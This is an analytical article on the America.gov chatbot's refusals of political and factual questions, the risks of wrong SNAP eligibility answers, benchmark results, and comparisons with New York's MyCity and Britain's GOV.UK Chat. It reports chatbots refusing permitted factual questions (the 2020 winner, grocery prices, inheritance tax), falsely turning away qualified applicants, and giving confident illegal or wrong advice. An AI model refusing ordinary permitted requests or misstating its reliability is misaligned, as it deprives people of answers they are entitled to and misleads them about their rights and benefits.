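| 29 Sept., at launch | Who won in 2020 | Answered | Katz |
| 29 Sept., during Trump's speech | The 2020 election, impeachment, felony convictions | Refused | Weissert |
| 29 Sept., afternoon | Grocery prices, answered that morning | Refused | Legum |
| 29 Sept., afternoon | Trump's attacks on voting | Answered | Democracy Docket |
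| 29 Sept., evening | Trump's claims of this kind | Answered | Legum |
| 30 Sept., about 9:15 a.m. | The 2020 winner, 6 January, Obama's birthplace | Refused, though a colleague got an answer on 2020 | Lotz |
| 30 Sept., before 10:32 a.m. | The 2020 election, fraud, inflation | Refused | Raw Story |
| 30 Sept., hour not given | Fraud in 2020 | Refused | The Straits Times |
| 30 Sept., hour not given | "Worst inflation" under Biden | Answered | The Straits Times |
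| 30 Sept., about 4:45 p.m. | The 2020 winner, 6 January, Obama's birthplace | Answered | Lotz |

Dale and the French news agency AFP asked different questions about inflation, which may explain why their results seem contradictory. Dale asked whether Trump inherited the worst inflation in history. AFP, whose report The Straits Times carried, asked whether the country had its worst inflation ever under Biden, and the chatbot said that official price data did not support this. The two may also have asked hours apart.

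None of these testers reported that the chatbot switched to Trump's version of events. They got either a correct answer or no answer. All of these tests date from the first two days.

### Did someone change the chatbot?

Several headlines go further than the evidence. Fortune ran AP's report under a headline saying that the White House made the chatbot stop answering, but the report establishes only that the answers changed. Tech Times UK wrote of the system "altering its code in real time" without offering evidence. AFP was more careful, saying it was unclear whether the administration had adjusted any settings.

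David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel agency, gave Lotz three innocent explanations. The first was chance, since a question near the line between factual and "too political" could get an answer on one attempt and a refusal on the next.

A constant refusal rate doesn't explain the sequence well, though. If the chatbot had refused such questions half the time from the start, the probability of getting all eight of the answers that AP, Variety and Legum reported between them from around the launch would be 0.5⁸, or about 1 in 250. If the refusal rate was only 5%, eight answers would be unsurprising, but the three refusals that Lotz got on Wednesday morning would have a probability of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. These calculations are rough, because the attempts were neither independent nor a random sample. Even so, the refusal rate probably went up at some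 point on Tuesday.

Nesting's second explanation is that the site uses both Gemini and Grok, which may have different limits on what they will answer. This would explain why two colleagues got different responses at about the same time. It would explain the shift during Tuesday only if the share of questions going to each model also changed. Heavy traffic could have caused such a change, but this is a guess.

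The third is caching, the site's reuse of stored answers. Caching can make a change reach people at different times, because some keep getting the old answer after others get the new one. But it cannot have caused the first refusal, because something had to generate it before the site could store it.

I think the most likely explanation is that someone tightened the chatbot's standing instructions or a filter around midday on Tuesday, and that people kept adjusting it over the next day. Engineers could have done this without a politician telling them to. A hurried rule against political questions would probably block too many questions, including one about grocery prices, and someone would then have to loosen it. But a political order that officials dropped once the press noticed would produce much the same changes in the chatbot's answers.

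Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Lotz that the fluctuation could be a matter of probability, but that the guardrails might also be steering the output towards what the president or his party wants. The published tests can't settle this, partly because reporters asked almost entirely about claims Trump had made, so nearly all refusals would concern subjects awkward for him. A fairer test would include false claims by prominent Democrats, tested in the same hour and with the same wording. It would also include the question of who won the 2024 election. If the chatbot answered that but refused the same question about 2020, a general rule against politics would be an unlikely explanation.

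The White House has not explained why the answers changed. According to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026), an unnamed official told Dale on Tuesday that the site would "continue to be updated" with more features and the most accurate federal information. The official added that "the President and Administration have been clear about issues surrounding the 2020 election". The remark about updates doesn't explain the refusals, because replacing a correct answer with a refusal doesn't make a site more accurate. The remark about 2020 suggests that the White House disliked the chatbot's answer on that election, but it doesn't establish that anyone acted on that. The GSA did not immediately respond when Lotz asked about the guardrails.

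### The case for refusing

A site for renewing passports and replacing Social Security cards doesn't particularly need to settle arguments about the president, any more than a passport clerk does. Using a government chatbot to judge politicians' claims also carries some risk, because a later version could be used against the president's opponents, with official authority and less accuracy. People who welcomed the first day's answers might object to that.

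The site's FAQ offers some support for this reading, since it excludes "campaign or party information", but the chatbot's refusals went further. It told Lotz that it answers only questions about government services and official information, and that it does not provide "political commentary, including election results". The 2020 election result is official information published by the National Archives, and grocery price figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics are not party information either.

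A narrower rule would be easier to defend. The chatbot could decline to judge whether a politician is honest or a policy is wise, but still report what federal records contain. It would give the electoral count and the inflation rate and let readers compare them with what Trump says. This rule would not help where the official sources are wrong, as on vaccines and autism, but it would be predictable.

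Announcing the rule matters nearly as much as choosing it well. Someone who asked on Tuesday morning who won the 2020 election, and asked again an hour or two later, could see that the answer was gone but not whether the reason was a sensible limit on the site's scope or an order to spare the president embarrassment. The user couldn't get an explanation from the chatbot either, which told Axios that it could not share its internal instructions.

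### Do the federal rules on neutral AI apply?

In *America.gov Knew Biden Won. Then It Stopped Answering*, the blogger robcruise (2026) argues that the refusals break the administration's own rules requiring government AI to be truthful and nonpartisan. The argument is partly convincing, but the rules fit this case less well than robcruise suggests.

In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directing agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must be truthful when people ask for facts, put historical accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. Under "ideological neutrality", a model must be a nonpartisan tool, and its developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into its output unless the user asks for them or can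 readily see them. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on writing the two principles into contracts and on the documentation agencies should get from vendors.

These purchasing rules set out the terms agencies should demand from a company such as Google or xAI. If the change on launch day was a new instruction from the National Design Studio, the customer made it, and both models could still meet every term of their contracts. Those contracts are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether they include the terms agencies should demand.

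Whether a refusal breaches either principle is also debatable. "I do not provide political commentary" is not a false statement about the election. A model that withholds a well-documented fact is arguably not putting historical accuracy first, and I find that persuasive as a reading of the order's purpose, but less so as a reading of its text. Neutrality depends largely on whether the rule behind the refusals treats both parties alike, which nobody outside the government knows. The order does at least give disclosure some value, since it lets vendors meet part of the neutrality principle by revealing a model's system prompt (its standing instructions).

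Executive Order 14432, which created America.gov, is more applicable because its requirement that the site's AI be "accurate, reliable, and transparent" covers the service itself and not only the companies that supply the models. An unannounced and unexplained change is hard to reconcile with "transparent". But the White House is largely responsible for enforcing an executive order of this kind, and the studio is part of the White House.

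### What a public change log would settle

A change log is a dated list of changes to a piece of software. This is an invented entry for launch day: "29 September, 11:50 a.m. New instruction: decline questions about election results. Reason: outside the purpose of the site." To be useful here, the log would have to cover the instructions, the filters and the versions of the two models, since Google or xAI could change how the chatbot answers without the studio changing anything.

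Such an entry would show that someone changed the chatbot, and when. Users could also read the rule's wording, compare it with the FAQ, and test it on questions about both parties. Later entries would show whether the answers came back on Tuesday evening because somebody withdrew the rule. If a complete log had no entry for that day, Nesting's innocent explanations would be much more credible.

Publishing every instruction word for word could help people get round the site's security measures. The operators could avoid most of that risk by summarising the security-related instructions or delaying their release, while publishing in full any rule about which subjects the chatbot will discuss.

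A log would not reveal motive, because an official who wanted to spare Trump embarrassment could enter "outside the purpose of the site" as the reason, and the entry would look the same as an honest one. The motive would be harder to hide in the wording of the rule, because an instruction to decline all questions about election results would also have to cover the elections that Trump won.

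## How a benefits answer can be wrong

A wrong answer about a benefit can cost a household hundreds of dollars a month, and it is hard to notice because people who ask usually don't know the rules. By contrast, people who couldn't get America.gov to name the winner of the 2020 election could look it up elsewhere in seconds.

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly called food stamps, helps people on low incomes buy food. The federal government pays for the benefits and sets most of the rules, but states run the programme and can vary some of them. A chatbot can give only an eligibility answer, which is general, non-binding information about who qualifies. The state makes the eligibility determination, which is the official decision on whether a household qualifies.

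### A constructed example

The household in this example is constructed, and no published test shows America.gov making these particular mistakes.

A parent with two children lives in southern Arkansas, a few miles from Louisiana. The parent works full-time for $2,920 a month before tax, pays $1,400 a month for rent and utilities, and has less in savings than the $3,000 federal limit for most households. Nobody in the household is over 60 or disabled. In early October 2026 the parent types, "I make $2,920 a month and have two kids. Can we get food stamps?"

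Most households have to pass two income tests. Their gross income, which USDA, the federal agriculture department, defines as all income that counts before deductions, can't exceed 130% of the federal poverty level. Their net income, which is what remains after deductions, can't exceed 100%. USDA's *SNAP* (2026), the yearly notice to state agencies, sets these limits at $2,960 and $2,277 a month for three people from 1 October. This household's gross income is $40 below the limit.

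For the net test, a working household deducts 20% of its earnings, here $584, and a standard deduction, which is $217 for a household of three:

$2,920 − $584 − $217 = $2,119

It can also deduct housing costs above half of that figure, up to a cap of $769:

$1,400 − $1,059.50 = $340.50

That leaves a net income of $1,778.50, well under the limit. The benefit is the maximum for the household's size minus 30% of net income, since the programme expects families to spend about that share of their own money on food. The maximum here is $808, and 30% of net income is $534 when rounded up to a whole dollar, so the family would get $274 a month. A good answer would therefore be "probably yes", with a link to the Arkansas agency that decides.

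### Four wrong answers

An answer can be wrong because it relies on **an outdated page**. SNAP income limits change every 1 October, which in 2026 was two days after America.gov launched. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Income Eligibility Standards* lists a gross limit of $2,888 for three people until 30 September. The family was $32 over that limit on launch day, so "no" was the correct answer until the new limit took effect two days later.

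Gebbia's promise of immediate updates doesn't remove this risk, since an agency can publish a new table and leave the old one online. A chatbot could also have applied the October figures too early on launch day, because USDA had issued them on 21 August.

A chatbot's answer can be wrong because the user leaves out a fact. Suppose the parent also receives $150 a month in child support and doesn't think to mention it. Propel's *SNAP income limits by state (2026)*, a guide from a company that makes an app for checking benefit balances, lists child support among the income that counts. Gross income is then $3,070, which is $110 over the limit in Arkansas. A chatbot that doesn't ask about other income would wrongly say the parent qualifies. People could easily make a similar mistake with their wages. Someone who earns $3,200 before tax and takes home $2,800 may well type the take-home figure.

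An answer can also be wrong because it applies another state's rules. If the same family, child support included, lived a few miles south in Louisiana, a higher gross income limit might apply. Louisiana's ordinary limit is also 130% of the poverty level, but *B-640-SNAP Income Limits* (2025), a state policy document, sets it at 200% for "broad-based categorically eligible" households, which qualify through a link to another assistance programme. Federal rules give states this option. At current poverty levels, 200% is about $4,550 for three people. If Louisiana still applies that policy and the family falls in this category, it easily passes the gross income test. Its net income is $2,003.50 and its benefit would be about $206 a month.

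A chatbot that used the national table would tell this family it doesn't qualify. The prompt doesn't name a state, and a system that answers from federal pages would tend to find the federal limit. According to FedScoop, the site's privacy notice allows it to use a visitor's approximate location. That should help it identify the right state, though it may pick the wrong one for a visitor near a state line.

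An answer can be wrong because it leaves out an exception. In the Arkansas example, suppose the third person is the parent's 67-year-old mother rather than a second child, and the extra $150 is her pension. Gross income is still $3,070, but the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *SNAP Eligibility* applies the gross test only to households with no elderly or disabled member. This family needs to pass only the net test, which it does, so it would also get about $206.

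Under Louisiana's *J-300-SNAP Income Eligibility Chart* (2025), anyone who is 60 or over or receives certain disability payments triggers the exception. A one-line summary such as "a family of three must earn less than $2,960" is accurate for most families but omits the exception.

| Household | Gross income | Gross limit | Correct answer | Error | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas, from 1 October | $2,920 | $2,960 | Yes, about $274 | Outdated page | No |
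| Arkansas, with $150 child support | $3,070 | $2,960 | No | Missing fact | Yes |
| Louisiana, with $150 child support | $3,070 | About $4,550 | Yes, about $206 | Wrong jurisdiction | No |
| Arkansas, with a 67-year-old and her $150 pension | $3,070 | None | Yes, about $206 | Dropped exception | No |

None of these errors requires a hallucination, only a genuine government figure that doesn't fit the family.

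### What a false "no" and a false "yes" cost

If the outdated table leads the first Arkansas family not to apply, the family loses $274 a month, or $3,288 over a year. SNAP benefits normally run from the date of the application, so the family can't claim the lost months later. It also has no official denial to appeal.

A false "yes" usually does less harm. The Arkansas family with child support fills in the form, collects payslips, attends an interview and is refused. But the family could be overpaid if the chatbot's answer also leads the parent to believe that child support doesn't count, the parent leaves it off the form, and the state misses the omission. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* describes such overpayments as debts that agencies seek to recover. Six months of payments at $274 would leave the family owing $1,644, and agencies can recover the money even after an honest mistake.

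A rough calculation suggests how cautious a chatbot should be about saying no. Suppose an application takes five hours, worth about $84 at this parent's wage, and a successful one brings six months of benefits, worth $1,644. If p is the chance that the family qualifies, applying is worthwhile when

p × $1,644 > $84,

that is, when p is above about 5%. The five hours are a guess, and the sum leaves out the risk of debt and the burden that hopeless applications place on state offices. Still, a family near the limit should almost always apply. "You may be over the usual limit, but exceptions apply and your state decides" would be a much safer answer than "no".

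### How language models do on benefit questions

The closest test to this example is *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which the AI testing company Vals AI built with support from the Center for Civic Futures. It contains 459 SNAP scenarios, each with a marking scheme validated by SNAP policy experts. Each model completed 230 questions, according to the published run data. On 12 October, with web search and follow-up questions allowed, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came first with 76.93%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 69.76% and xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 65.63%.

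Models are improving quickly at this. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, from February, scored 53.79% under the same conditions, 16 points below Gemini 4 Argon. Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* found a similar trend with a single question, "I have $10,000 in the bank, can I be eligible for SNAP?" Newer models were better at explaining that the answer depends on the state. A year-old score is therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

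Vals AI also measured how much web search and the ability to ask questions helped. In the original study, models averaged 28.2% when they answered a single prompt without searching the web. The average rose to 32.7% with web search, 52.7% with a conversation in which the model could ask questions, and 58.4% with both. This fits the constructed example, where searching the web would not reveal the child support.

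But the size of that effect depends heavily on the test. In the June version of Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), conversation added only about 7 points, roughly as much as web search. After the revision, scores for single answers fell sharply, while scores with both conversation and web search barely changed. Both versions support the claim that asking questions helps, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how much.

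The test also simulated the person answering the models' questions, and software may supply missing details more readily than a tired parent would. Ordinary people in the British health experiment often left such details out.

Vals AI found that models had trouble with local procedures (such as how to reschedule a missed interview), some recent changes in the law, and questions that combine several rules. They averaged 54.8% on the 43 questions about income and 55.1% on the 22 about who counts as part of a household. Scores for narrower topics are much less reliable because they are based on fewer questions. The lowest score, 41.2% for questions about denials, is based on three questions.

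The company concluded that general-purpose AI is not yet reliable enough for benefits guidance, which is reasonable for a family that would act on an answer without checking it. But the marking schemes cover several criteria, and an answer can lose marks for leaving out a useful step, so a score of 70% doesn't necessarily mean that 30% of families would get the wrong yes-or-no answer. AI should also be compared with the phone lines that families might otherwise use. Vals AI notes that waits on state lines routinely exceed an hour, and a parent who gives up gets no answer.

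*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested how models handle exceptions in rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". Its 225 scenarios covered British immigration rules, insurance wording and an invented law on certifying spacecraft. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of the 68 spacecraft scenarios right. When the researchers ran each of the seven failures ten more times, it got all 70 attempts wrong, each time turning away an applicant who qualified.

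A user could not have checked that model's answer by asking it again. When the researchers prompted it to examine each exemption separately, false refusals fell from seven to four, but the model wrongly approved 20 applicants and its accuracy dropped to about 65%. By April most of the original failures had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed.

The researchers work for Aethis, which is developing its own rule-checking system. They scored that system against rules it had been given in formal code, so its perfect result on the 225 scenarios is unsurprising. None of the scenarios involved SNAP, but SNAP's gross income test has the same structure on a smaller scale, since a household must pass it unless a member is elderly or disabled.

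*Retrieval Challenges in Low-Resource Public Service Information* (2026) describes a chatbot for finding food pantries. On 50 simulated questions, one version answered 46% correctly and another 52%. Those figures are of little use today because the versions used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old one. The causes of the errors are more relevant because they closely match the constructed example. The chatbot found pantries in the wrong county, failed to ask for a missing location, and mishandled conditions such as a requirement to show ID.

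A chatbot can avoid some errors by declining to answer until it has the facts it needs. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models on questions about British government services. Its dataset has 22,066 questions and answers, which a language model generated from pages on the British government's website. The models rarely declined to answer, wrote at length, and varied a lot in accuracy. Answering readily is a fault when the prompt lacks the deciding fact, as it does for the family with child support, but not necessarily on this benchmark, where the questions came from pages that contain the answers.

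### No published scores for America.gov

As of early December 2026, neither the GSA nor the National Design Studio appears to have published an accuracy figure for America.gov's benefits answers, and no one seems to have published an independent test of them. The scores for Gemini and Grok can't substitute for a measure of those answers' accuracy.

Gebbia named the two model families but not the versions, and the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 4 Argon shows how much the version matters. America.gov also adds its own instructions, filters and selection of pages. A well-chosen set of official pages could raise a model's score above what it gets from searching the open web, which Vals AI identified as a subject for future research. But limiting the model to those pages could hurt its answers on SNAP, since the deciding rule may be in a state manual. Louisiana hosts the document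 with its 200% limit on a commercial service, so a search confined to government addresses would miss it.

In the Vals AI test, Claude Opus 4.8 took about 13 minutes per question on average and ran about 19 web searches. A public chatbot has to reply much faster, so it may not be able to check as many sources. It is also unclear how often America.gov asks follow-up questions.

Testers could start with *SNAP scenarios*, a dataset of 500 questions written to reflect the errors found in national checks of SNAP payments, which marks the answers that depend on the state. All Tech Is Human's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI*, which describes a pilot test with 30 expert-validated questions, argues that overall accuracy hides the patterns that matter. Suppose two chatbots each correctly answer 80 of 100 questions about families like the constructed one. If one makes 20 false refusals and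 those families don't apply, together they lose $32,880 over six months. If the other makes 20 false approvals and the families fill in their forms honestly, together they waste about $1,680 worth of time. A useful test would count the two errors separately and use pairs of questions that differ by a single fact, such as the date or the grandmother's age.

### Changing the systems behind the chatbot

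Even with a more accurate chatbot, the parent would still have to find out about SNAP, ask the right question and then apply to the state. *Ex-government tech leaders pitch new vision for America.gov* (Robles, 30 October 2026) reported that former government technologists had proposed going beyond a single website and changing the underlying systems that determine eligibility and enrol people in federal and state programmes.

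For the family in Arkansas, such a system might check wage records against the current limit and tell the parent that the household qualifies, or even enrol it. The parent wouldn't need to know when the limits change. The system could look up the child support and the grandmother's age in other records, where agencies have them and the law allows it. These checks would address the causes of all four errors, while better wording from the chatbot would mainly help with the dropped exception.

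The scale of the problem gives the idea some support. The Roosevelt Institute's *Public Digital Infrastructure for a Safety Net That Delivers*, published in November, estimates that more than $227 billion in benefits authorised by Congress goes undelivered each year. The institute, a progressive think tank, has a separate plan that also calls for automatic enrolment and shared digital infrastructure. It argues that a future administration could do much of this under existing law.

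America.gov's builders control very little of the underlying systems. According to FedScoop, Bati said that the White House, the studio and the GSA "don't own" the functions the site will offer. States make the decisions on SNAP, so a federal team would need dozens of state agencies to change their systems. The rules also differ between programmes. *Government service delivery needs standard definitions, former government tech leaders say* (Robles, 2026) describes an earlier proposal for Congress to align common definitions across federal programmes. That would make the rules easier for people and software to apply. It would also change who qualifies, because any common definition of a household or of income would leave some families better off and others worse off.

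A smaller step would be to take the calculation out of the language model. The chatbot could ask a fixed set of questions and pass the replies to ordinary software that holds each state's current limits. Someone would have to keep the rules in that software up to date. *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, describes four experiments on whether language models can help with that work for SNAP and Medicaid. An official could check a rule once before thousands of families rely on it, which isn't possible when a model writes a new answer each time. A mistake in the code would affect every family in the same position, but officials could find and correct it in one place.

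Technologists who spoke to FedScoop after the launch said the site should be judged by whether it could securely make services easier to access, and that the chatbot wasn't there yet. Bati measures success by the hours it saves Americans at home. This measure is seriously flawed for benefits because it can count a wrong answer as a success. A parent whom the chatbot wrongly tells "no" avoids several hours of paperwork but loses $274 a month. Counting how many eligible people go on to receive the benefit would reveal that failure.

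## Earlier government chatbots in New York City and Britain

Before America.gov existed, New York City and the British government built chatbots that answer from official pages, and outsiders know far more about their performance than about America.gov's. New York released its chatbot on a public website, and journalists and then auditors found its faults. Britain ran trials for more than two years before a general release and published many of the results.

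### New York's MyCity chatbot

In its October 2023 announcement, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, the NYC Mayor's Office promised that a chatbot would give business owners "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service and was part of MyCity, a portal meant to put the city's services in one place.

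Five months later The Markup, a nonprofit news organisation that investigates technology, asked the chatbot questions that a landlord or an employer might ask. *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, first published on 29 March 2024 and republished in 2026, reported that following many of the answers would have been illegal. The chatbot said that landlords did not have to accept tenants with Section 8 vouchers, which are federal help with rent. New York City forbids landlords to turn these tenants away, except in small buildings where the landlord or the landlord's family lives. The chatbot also said that a restaurant could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law prohibits, and that employers could take a share of workers' tips. When Rosalind Black, who directs housing work at Legal Services NYC, then tried the chatbot, it told her that a landlord could lock out a tenant and charge any rent.

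In the earlier SNAP example, a wrong answer mostly harms the family that receives it, but here much of the harm would fall on tenants and workers who had never used the chatbot and had no chance to check what it said.

The answers also varied. The chatbot once correctly told a Markup reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten staff members asked the same question, it told all ten that landlords did not. If it had been right half the time, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row would have been about 1 in 1,000. Quartz later asked about tenants on rental assistance and got the correct answer, either by luck or because the city had started to make changes.

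Quartz pointed out that the city's own website says this kind of discrimination has been illegal since 2008. The error therefore probably didn't come from an inaccurate official page, whereas the CDC's text on vaccines and autism was itself wrong. The chatbot may have failed to find or use the right page. It may also have had no access to it, since it relied on material from the small-business department, an unlikely source of housing law. Users would have had difficulty noticing the error because the chatbot often gave no links, although a note on the page told them to check the links.

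### The city's response

Adams kept the chatbot online. He conceded that its answers were "wrong in some areas", according to Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024), and promised that his team would fix them. One of his advisers compared it to the early days of MapQuest, an online map that improved with use. The comparison has some merit because users find errors that builders miss, but checking the chatbot against a short list of well-known employment rules would have caught the answer about tips before launch.

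The city also added a more prominent warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*, 2024). Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible" (NYU Tandon, *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*).

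Officials improved some answers and seem to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would answer. In March 2025 they widened it again by adding material from 311, the city's general information service. The chatbot was still officially a test version, and the technology office told auditors it had no plans to change that.

Those auditors worked for the city's comptroller, its elected financial watchdog. The NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), published on 30 December, describes how the chatbot refused to answer a question about restaurant rubbish, then answered in detail when the auditors repeated it word for word. The chatbot also gave no useful reply to a question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" but answered in detail when they wrote "5 year old kid". The auditors worried that this sensitivity to wording would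 disadvantage people with learning disabilities or limited English.

The technology office replied that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors objected that the office had divided by the number of prompts "recorded" instead of the number of questions people asked. Dividing by questions asked, they put accuracy for August 2025 at between 84.8% and 92.7%. Even those figures depend largely on the office's own marking of the answers, and its report for that month listed no inconsistent answers.

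The two sides also disagreed about user feedback. Of the 70 people who clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down" in July and August, 50 chose "thumbs down", so the auditors reported 71% dissatisfaction. The office preferred a figure of about 2.25%, which is close to 50 divided by the roughly 2,200 questions asked. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many users were unhappy, because the office's method counts everyone who didn't click as satisfied, while the auditors' method relies on the few who clicked, and annoyed people may be more likely to do so.

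In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could help close a $12 billion budget gap. He put its cost at around half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of his transition team had read the press investigation and suggested the cut. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February, though the technology office's own accuracy figures would not have led it to do so.

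### Britain's trials

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the British government's main website, GOV.UK, built a first version of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023. Colleagues tried to break it in three internal phases, and a dozen users tested it. GDS then invited 1,000 people to a private trial.

The Government Digital Service (GDS)'s *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reported that nearly 70% of 157 survey respondents found the chatbot's replies useful, and just under 65% were satisfied. GDS said accuracy fell short of what GOV.UK needs. The chatbot invented some information, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions, and some pages were too long for it to process. Some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

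Before the next trial, GDS added filters on what the chatbot would answer, links for checking each answer, and a longer introduction for new users. Specialists at HMRC, the tax authority, scored some answers, and GDS compared others with model answers by its own writers. Government Digital Service's *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) announced a trial that November, with access through a waiting list. The trial ran on 30 business pages, according to Markson's *DSIT ramps up GOV.UK AI Chatbot trial* (2024). More than 10,000 people took part and asked nearly 24,000 questions.

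During that trial, GDS noticed that the chatbot could not confidently answer some questions because of how people phrased them, and some people got no answer. GDS therefore let it ask clarifying questions. In 2025, it gave 641 people a test version in the GOV.UK app, and they asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reported 90% accuracy, up from 76% in its earliest benchmark, and said the chatbot now answered 88% of questions within its scope.

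If the 90% applies only to the questions that got an answer, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate one. But GDS marks strictly. It counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published guidance, and many of the answers that failed got part of the question right.

In the app survey, 73% found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. Only 45 people responded, so each figure has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 percentage points. Satisfaction was about the same as in 2023, despite two years of work and much better models. Slow replies may be part of the reason. The chatbot took 10.7 seconds on average to reply, and test users were happier when GDS simulated faster answers.

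The cause of the gain in accuracy is also hard to identify because GDS changed models between the three trials, from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o and then Anthropic's Claude, while also rebuilding the search and the instructions around them. GDS credits both its staff and the newer models.

### How GOV.UK Chat limits sources, filters questions and warns users

*GOV.UK Chat*, the official record of the system from the science and technology department (DSIT), which includes GDS, describes the 2025 version. GDS removed pages likely to contain personal data and others unsuited to a chatbot, reducing GOV.UK's more than 700,000 pages to about 100,000. By the 2026 launch, GDS described the source as 80,000 pages of guidance. The chatbot cannot search other government sites, such as that of the national statistics office, or look into anyone's benefit claim.

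When someone types a question into GOV.UK Chat, software first checks it for patterns such as phone numbers, email addresses and 16-digit card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds one. A language model then sorts the remaining messages into types, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions about guidance, and chooses a different response for each. For questions about guidance, the search software picks passages by meaning, then reorders them to favour types of page that content specialists at the Government Digital Service consider current and relevant. The service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) adds that the chatbot gives a "partial" answer when the guidance covers only some of what the user asked.

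After the model writes an answer, another check looks for personal advice and for problems of tone or quality. The user sees the answer only if it passes, so GDS can't shorten the wait by showing the first words while the model writes the rest. A false statement about tax could well pass the check if it is written calmly and has no hint of personal advice.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) found it hard to warn users that its chatbot could be wrong. Neither a note on the start page nor a separate page before the chat worked. *How we’re designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that some users believed that errors could come only from their own badly worded questions, that answers drawn from GOV.UK could not be wrong, or that they would spot any mistake. GDS then switched to a series of short messages in the chat that users had to acknowledge. Just under 80% of research participants then understood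 that the chatbot could be wrong, a clear improvement, although GDS had previously asked the question slightly differently.

### The release and the tests since

GDS released the chatbot to GOV.UK app users on 26 March 2026 without advertising it. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). The app had 563,000 registered users that week, and they had to opt in to the chatbot (Trendall, *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, 2026). GDS said the chatbot was performing as well as in the last trial, but it does not seem to have published a new accuracy figure since.

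Outside testers were less satisfied, at least on tax. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which works on tax for people who cannot pay for advice, tested the chatbot with a range of common questions in May. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that it answered a question about bank interest fully and correctly. But the chatbot also said that someone who gave a house to a sister would owe no capital gains tax. British law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe a large amount of tax.

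In a third case, a pensioner with a £33,000 pension asked about repaying a winter heating payment. The chatbot replied, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." That is wrong if other income takes the person's total over £35,000. The chatbot then suggested checking the threshold, but some people will stop reading at "no". This is the same problem as the unmentioned child support in the SNAP example, and one follow-up question about other income would have solved it.

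LITRG gave no score but thought accuracy on tax was below 90%, though it acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than the government's. According to Horton's *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026), The Times reported that the tax expert Dan Neidle also found misleading answers on capital gains tax and childcare. ICAEW's *Government’s AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026) suggests that the chatbot has trouble with harder questions partly because it uses HMRC's public guidance but not its manuals, which contain much more detail.

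The chatbot was too confident about the gift of a house, but it could also be too cautious. A writer for the consumer group Which? asked it three times how to reduce inheritance tax, then reworded the question, and never got an answer. The filter against advice was presumably responsible, although GOV.UK publishes general rules on inheritance tax that the chatbot could have used.

### How America.gov compares

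| | MyCity chatbot | GOV.UK Chat | America.gov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published testing | Little before launch, an audit in 2025 | Results from several trials | No accuracy figure apparent |
| Release | Public from the start, labelled a pilot | Invited users, a waiting list, app testers, then all app users | Open to everyone on the first day |
| Permitted sources | City business pages, later 311 material | About 80,000 pages of GOV.UK guidance | Official government websites |
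| Sign-in for questions | Visitors had to accept its limits by 2026 | Account needed, but no identity check | None |
| Correction of errors | Warnings, some better answers, a narrower scope | Changes tested across all topics and described in public | Unexplained changes to political answers |

The table is slightly too favorable to Britain. GDS has not released its test questions, so outsiders cannot repeat its measurements or check its statement that GOV.UK Chat beats widely used consumer assistants on government questions. The 90% figure also can't be compared with New York's figures, because the two governments evidently graded answers very differently. By the auditors' recalculation, New York's chatbot, which a mayor called unusable, was about as accurate as the one Britain considered ready for release.

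GDS has published enough detail for outsiders to challenge its work, including the exact model version used in its 2025 trial. America.gov's builders may have tested it thoroughly in private, but Gebbia has named only the model families behind it.

America.gov is also being released in stages, in a sense, because forms and applications come later. But this limited only what people could do with it, whereas the Government Digital Service (GDS) limited how many people were exposed to early mistakes. GDS is also more cautious about the next step. Its *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) describes simple transactions as something GDS is exploring, while America.gov has a target of early 2027.

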